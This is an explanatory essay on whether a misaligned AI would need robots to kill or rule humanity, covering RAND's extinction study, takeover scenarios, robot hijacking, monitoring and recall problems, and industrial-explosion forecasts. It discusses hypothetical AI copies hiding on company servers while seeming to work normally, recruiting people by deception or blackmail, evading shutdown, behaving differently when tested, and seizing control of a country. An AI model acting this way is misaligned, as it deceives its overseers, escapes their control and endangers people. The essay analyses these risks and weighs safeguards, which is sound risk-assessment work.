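AI runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people supply all of them. If an AI released a virus that killed everyone, nobody would run the power stations, the grid would fail, and the AI would soon stop too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, summarises one speaker's stronger claim that if civilisation collapsed, an AI dependent on human infrastructure would die out but some humans would survive.

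On this view, an AI that aimed to exterminate people and survive without them would first need robots that could run all of industry without human help, including building more robots and, hardest of all, making new chips. This would be difficult to hide, and governments could respond by bombing data centres or cutting off their power. Nanotechnology, in the form of tiny self-copying machines, might let an AI prepare quickly and in secret, but many people doubt that such machines will ever exist. Without them, the AI would probably have to gain control of a country and build up its robots there before attacking with some mix of engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones.

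The argument that a misaligned AI needs its own machines applies only to an AI that wants both to kill everyone and to survive. An AI indifferent to its own survival could attack without robots. One that ruled people instead of killing them could have them keep the power stations running. An AI could also behave well while it waits for more capable robots, which companies are building anyway.

Another reply is that a few robots might be enough to start with. After a catastrophe, they could salvage motors and batteries from cars and get power from rooftop solar panels, which can last 25 to 30 years. Ten robots that doubled in number every year would become about 10,000 in ten years. But a robot made from old car parts would probably be less precise than the one that built it, and the original robots would be wearing out. Making advanced chips requires an enormous supply chain, so the robots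 would probably break down before they could replace their own processors. An AI that cared about surviving would therefore have good reason not to risk starting with so few.

### RAND's four requirements

RAND examined the question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its three researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. They concluded that an AI would need four things, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists:

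1. a goal of wiping out humanity
2. integration with key cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment that computers control
3. a way to keep running with nobody left to maintain it
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to get people to act for it without noticing what it is doing.

The researchers applied these requirements to nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people are too numerous and spread out.

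Disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would leave 820,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even at 99.9999%, about 8,200 people would remain. Many survivors would be in isolated places, so the AI would need robots or human helpers to reach them while the infrastructure that kept it running was failing.

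Heating the planet until nobody could live on it would take a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year. The researchers considered this a true extinction threat, but they weren't sure how AI would help cause it. The AI would have to direct chemical production on a huge scale and hide both the factories and their effects.

Vermeer concludes that an AI would need all four capabilities to cause human extinction, but that someone could plausibly create one that had them, perhaps unintentionally. Two of the four involve machines, so RAND's analysis supports the idea that a lack of machines limits what an AI can do, at least when its aim is extinction.

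The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and led the country to surrender. However, the German army had already invaded, and the bombing worked as a threat because the same air force could do it again. Even if a conqueror needs to kill few people, it may still need many machines.

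The Observatory is more convincing about timing. Once an AI had control, it would be in no hurry, and it could order or pay people to build whatever it lacked. It could meet RAND's third requirement, survival without human maintainers, long after taking power. RAND studied only extinction, so its analysis doesn't rule this out.

### The case that computer access is enough

The opposing argument often begins with how many AIs there could be. Suppose it takes 10³⁰ calculations to train an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely, and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run one copy. The computing power used for training could then run

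10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ copy-seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year.

Three hundred million copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. The inputs to this estimate are very uncertain, but the argument can hold even if they are far off. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, there would still be three million copies, more than the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves combined.

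These AIs could make money by trading or selling software and use it to pay human allies, or they could recruit allies through deception or blackmail. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the AIs could work where nobody would know to shut them down. There, the AIs could design weapons, take over other people's equipment and arrange for factories to be built. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise suggests that a rogue AI that still needed human labour could gain power by influencing leaders, paying people or companies, and hacking infrastructure.

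Parts of this are easy to believe, since people already accept jobs offered by software, and models have already broken into real companies' networks. People could stop the AI by switching off its servers only if they knew which ones to switch off, and copies could hide on an AI company's own computers while appearing to do their normal work.

Millions of copies of an AI would find it harder to stay coordinated without any of them being caught. They might not share the same aims, and early failures would warn people, who would have a strong common interest in fighting back. The publicly reported break-ins of 2026 suggest that people would get some warnings, but not that governments would act on them in time.

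The argument from computer access also usually ends with AI-run factories, robots and weapons. On this view, an AI that lacked machines could get them with money and human help. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people would notice and stop the AI before it got them.

### Which machines matter for which aim

A misaligned AI might try to cause damage, hold power over people, or survive without them, and different fleets matter in each case.

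| Aim | What the AI would need | Fleets that matter most | Fleets that matter little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing damage | Brief access to other people's equipment | Grid batteries, power stations, connected cars | Factory arms in cells |
| Holding power over people | A lasting ability to reward, threaten and watch them | Military drones, and systems that people depend on or take orders from | Warehouse robots |
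| Surviving without people | Machines for every essential job, including repairs | Factory arms, mining machines, power and chip plants | Robotaxis |

An AI can **cause damage** without machines of its own. The most useful targets are systems that many people rely on and that one command can reach, so a platform that controls batteries matters more here than a much larger number of factory robot arms. Damage can also spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes services that fail together because they share a weakness from services that fail because another service has failed. It adds that even widespread failure wouldn't by itself be an existential catastrophe, because people might recover. Anyone who argues that it would be has to explain why the loss would be permanent.

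**Holding power over people** takes longer. An AI that cut off a city's electricity could make demands, but the threat would weaken as engineers learned to run the network by hand. Lasting control depends more on whether people carry out orders. Much of this obedience already works through computers, as when police arrest someone because a database shows a warrant. But soldiers and officials can still refuse. Alt and colleagues argue that military automation weakens this check on coups, because the number of people who have to agree could fall from thousands to a few leaders. The number of military drones that can act without an operator is therefore one of the most important figures for judging whether an AI could hold power, and no reliable public count exists.

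**Surviving without people** is by far the most demanding of the three. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes AI systems that could survive, reproduce and keep growing if there were no humans. They would need mines, factories, chip plants and power stations, and robots to operate and repair them. Robotaxis would be almost useless because there would be no passengers. Factory arms would be among the most valuable machines, even though they can do very little harm outside their cells.

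Present fleets are far from this. A person usually still operates the shovel that loads a driverless mine truck, and in Amazon's trial, Vulcan left more than a quarter of its assigned requests unfulfilled. Averages also overstate how well an AI could manage without people. If robots could do 99% of the jobs at a power station but couldn't replace a failed pump, the station would still stop.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee suggests it could take 50 years or longer. He compares it to self-driving cars, which took much longer to spread than many people expected.

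### "A software update away"

Vermeer, who doubts that AI could easily cause extinction, also co-wrote RAND's warning that a software update may be enough to make millions of robots act for a hostile AI or a person using one. The two views are compatible, because hijacked robots could cause terrible damage without threatening humanity's survival.

One of their scenarios is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the area's oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the roads and automated locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had by then replaced many of the workers who have the right skills.

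An update can change only what a machine's body and computer allow. It can't make a welding arm mobile, and a Hercules robot can do little except carry shelves around a warehouse. Cars fit the warning better, since many have cameras, accept updates over the air and can go almost anywhere. RAND worries most about mobile, dexterous robots, but few of these exist yet, and only about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025. Its warning is therefore mainly about robots that companies haven't built yet, and it wants rules now because designs are still cheap to change.

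Vermeer and colleagues suggest nine possible rules. Besides speed and force limits and updates only at wired charging stations, they propose the following. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The drawbacks are mostly inferences from how the machines work.)

| Proposal | Likely cost or weakness |
|---|---|
| Keep AGI out of robots' control software and use specialised AI instead | Robots would cope less well with unfamiliar jobs |
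| Forbid AGI to write or download control software unless a person authorises and supervises it | Reviewers may approve code that they don't understand |
| Block wireless signals except from authorised sources | Robotaxis need a connection for dispatch and remote help, so the exceptions would be broad |
| Give authorised people a secure wireless link to take control | An intruder who got into that link could control the robots |
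| Make robots obey keep-away signals near sensitive sites | False signals could stop robots doing useful work |
| Require safe shutdown modes | Drones need somewhere safe to land or crash |
| Make robots broadcast their location and status | A hijacked robot might send false information |

The ban on AGI in robot controllers would probably have the biggest downside. Google already uses a general-purpose model to plan a humanoid's actions, and such robots appeal largely because they can take on new tasks. Anthropic's robot dog experiment might satisfy the rule on writing control software, since a person approved Claude's commands, but approving commands isn't necessarily close supervision.

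RAND also recommends giving each robot only the hardware and software its job requires. A cleaning robot doesn't need hands strong enough to break a door. But companies want to sell one robot for many jobs, and the abilities that make a robot more useful also make it more dangerous if someone hijacks it. The researchers therefore see few, if any, restrictions that would reduce the risk everywhere without an economic cost. They also expect bans to be hard to enforce, since malicious builders would ignore them and legitimate companies might follow the wording while avoiding the intent.

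A plan for hijacked robots would be useful whatever the rules, but the US government may not have one. RAND ran a two-hour crisis exercise four times, with participants playing senior national security officials. They first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source, then learned a week later in the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted a plan to identify compromised systems, including robots, track them and shut them down. They indicated that the country had neither thought this through nor built the capabilities for it. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so a delay in identifying the attacker could delay the rest of the response.

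### Why robots are harder to recall

A company that finds a fault in an AI model on its own servers can withdraw the model or return to an earlier version. Alt and colleagues point out that this is harder with robots, because some may be out of contact and staff may have to visit each site. A robot with capable hands might also be able to tamper with its own safety devices. In the extreme case, robots could repair and build one another, and a recall would have to include machines that no manufacturer had on record.

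Monitoring a robot also has to be faster than monitoring text. A second AI model can take several seconds to review text before anyone sees it, but a robot's control loop may need its next command within milliseconds. Testing in advance is difficult because advanced models may recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. Tests with real robots are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically stage some of the dangerous situations.

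People who depend on robots could be reluctant to turn them off, even with an off switch that works. Alt and colleagues expect companies to redesign buildings around their machines, as has already happened in some warehouses and ports, and workers to lose the skills to do the job themselves. Stopping the robots in a hospital supply centre could then harm patients, even if leaving them on was also risky.

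In one respect, though, robots are easier to stop than software. They need energy, and Amazon's drive units recharge roughly every hour. If someone cut the power to their chargers, most would probably stop within hours. A model that had copied itself to unknown servers would be harder to stop this way. But cutting the power works only if people control the chargers. A stop command sent through fleet software would do little against an AI that ran that software. A separate, hardwired switch would be safer, like the independent protections in a chemical plant.

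### How fast the limit could disappear

Robots could eventually build more robots with little human help. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect it to begin after AI has automated most mental work, and to proceed more slowly than progress in software. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it is ready, but making millions of robots takes years.

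In their first stage, AI directs human workers. They estimate that better instructions could double each worker's output, better organisation could triple it, and people moving from office jobs could double the physical workforce. Together these would increase physical output about tenfold. This would give an AI a lot of influence over physical production before it had many robots, though the workers could still refuse its instructions.

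In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The world's stock of robots last doubled in about six years. With today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it could double in around a year. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make, with the growth rate itself doubling after every one to five doublings of the stock. Suppose it takes three, starting from 5 million robots:

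- Three doublings at one year each give 40 million robots after 3 years.
- Three more at six months each give 320 million after 4.5 years.

A possible third stage, based on nanotechnology, would be faster still. The authors call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar doubling time by a different method. He uses US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other, together with data on the machines and buildings each one needs. From these he calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and all the output went into making more equipment. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year in one central case, before allowing for construction delays and scarcer resources.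 The doubling time is then

ln 2 / 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months.

With construction delays, it is still well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would be about 20 months. A later instalment, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, estimates four to eight months if production methods also adapt to cheap robot labour.

The economic incentive would be strong. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night, replacing labour costing $30 an hour, would save $720 a day and pay for itself in six weeks.

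These doubling times apply to an economy already designed for rapid growth. Binder expects the transition from today's economy to take several years, partly because the machine tools for making robots are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

Chips may be the weakest point in this forecast. Binder argues that they make up too small a share of the necessary equipment to hold back growth for long. Commenters on his work reply that money may not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly. A broader objection, posted alongside Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, is that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly accepts this. He writes that forecasts of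 slow growth may be right if full automation never happens, but that whether it happens is a question about technology, not economics.

Estimates of robot production vary enormously with what they assume about AI:

| Source | Production or installations | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029 | The market keeps growing steadily |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 | Humanoids find a large market |
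| Binder | Tens of millions of robots | A few years after AGI |
| *Once robots can do physical jobs* | Perhaps 1 billion robots a year in under five years | Robots can do most physical work, and carmakers convert their factories |

The billion-robot estimate is a rough calculation inspired partly by the way American carmakers switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from about 10,000 humanoids a year at $100,000 each and assumes that the cost falls by 20% whenever production doubles. At a million a year, each robot would cost about $23,000, close to the $20,000 that Tesla is reportedly aiming for. At a billion a year, the same rule gives about $2,500, which may be less than the parts would cost, so the rule is less believable at that scale than at a million a year.

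Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, look in more detail at how fast production of comparable products has grown, how long factories take to build and whether suppliers could provide enough components. On such assumptions, 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030 seems plausible, with 10 million possible if everything goes well. Even 10 million would be small compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

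IFR's forecast is a useful check because it draws on suppliers' actual orders and installations. Its figures imply that annual installations will grow about 7% a year from 2026 to 2029, a rate at which they would double in ten years. If IFR keeps removing robots from its count after 12 years, the world's stock would rise from 5 million at the end of 2025 to roughly 6.7 million at the end of 2029. If the stock doubled every year instead, it would reach 80 million by then, about 12 times as many.

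IFR's forecast therefore shows no sign of an industrial explosion this decade, but it can't rule one out. It extrapolates from the present market, whereas Forethought and Binder ask what would happen once AI could do nearly all human work. An explosion might also begin with machines outside IFR's industrial figures, which cover factory arms but not humanoids, self-driving excavators or most other mobile machines.
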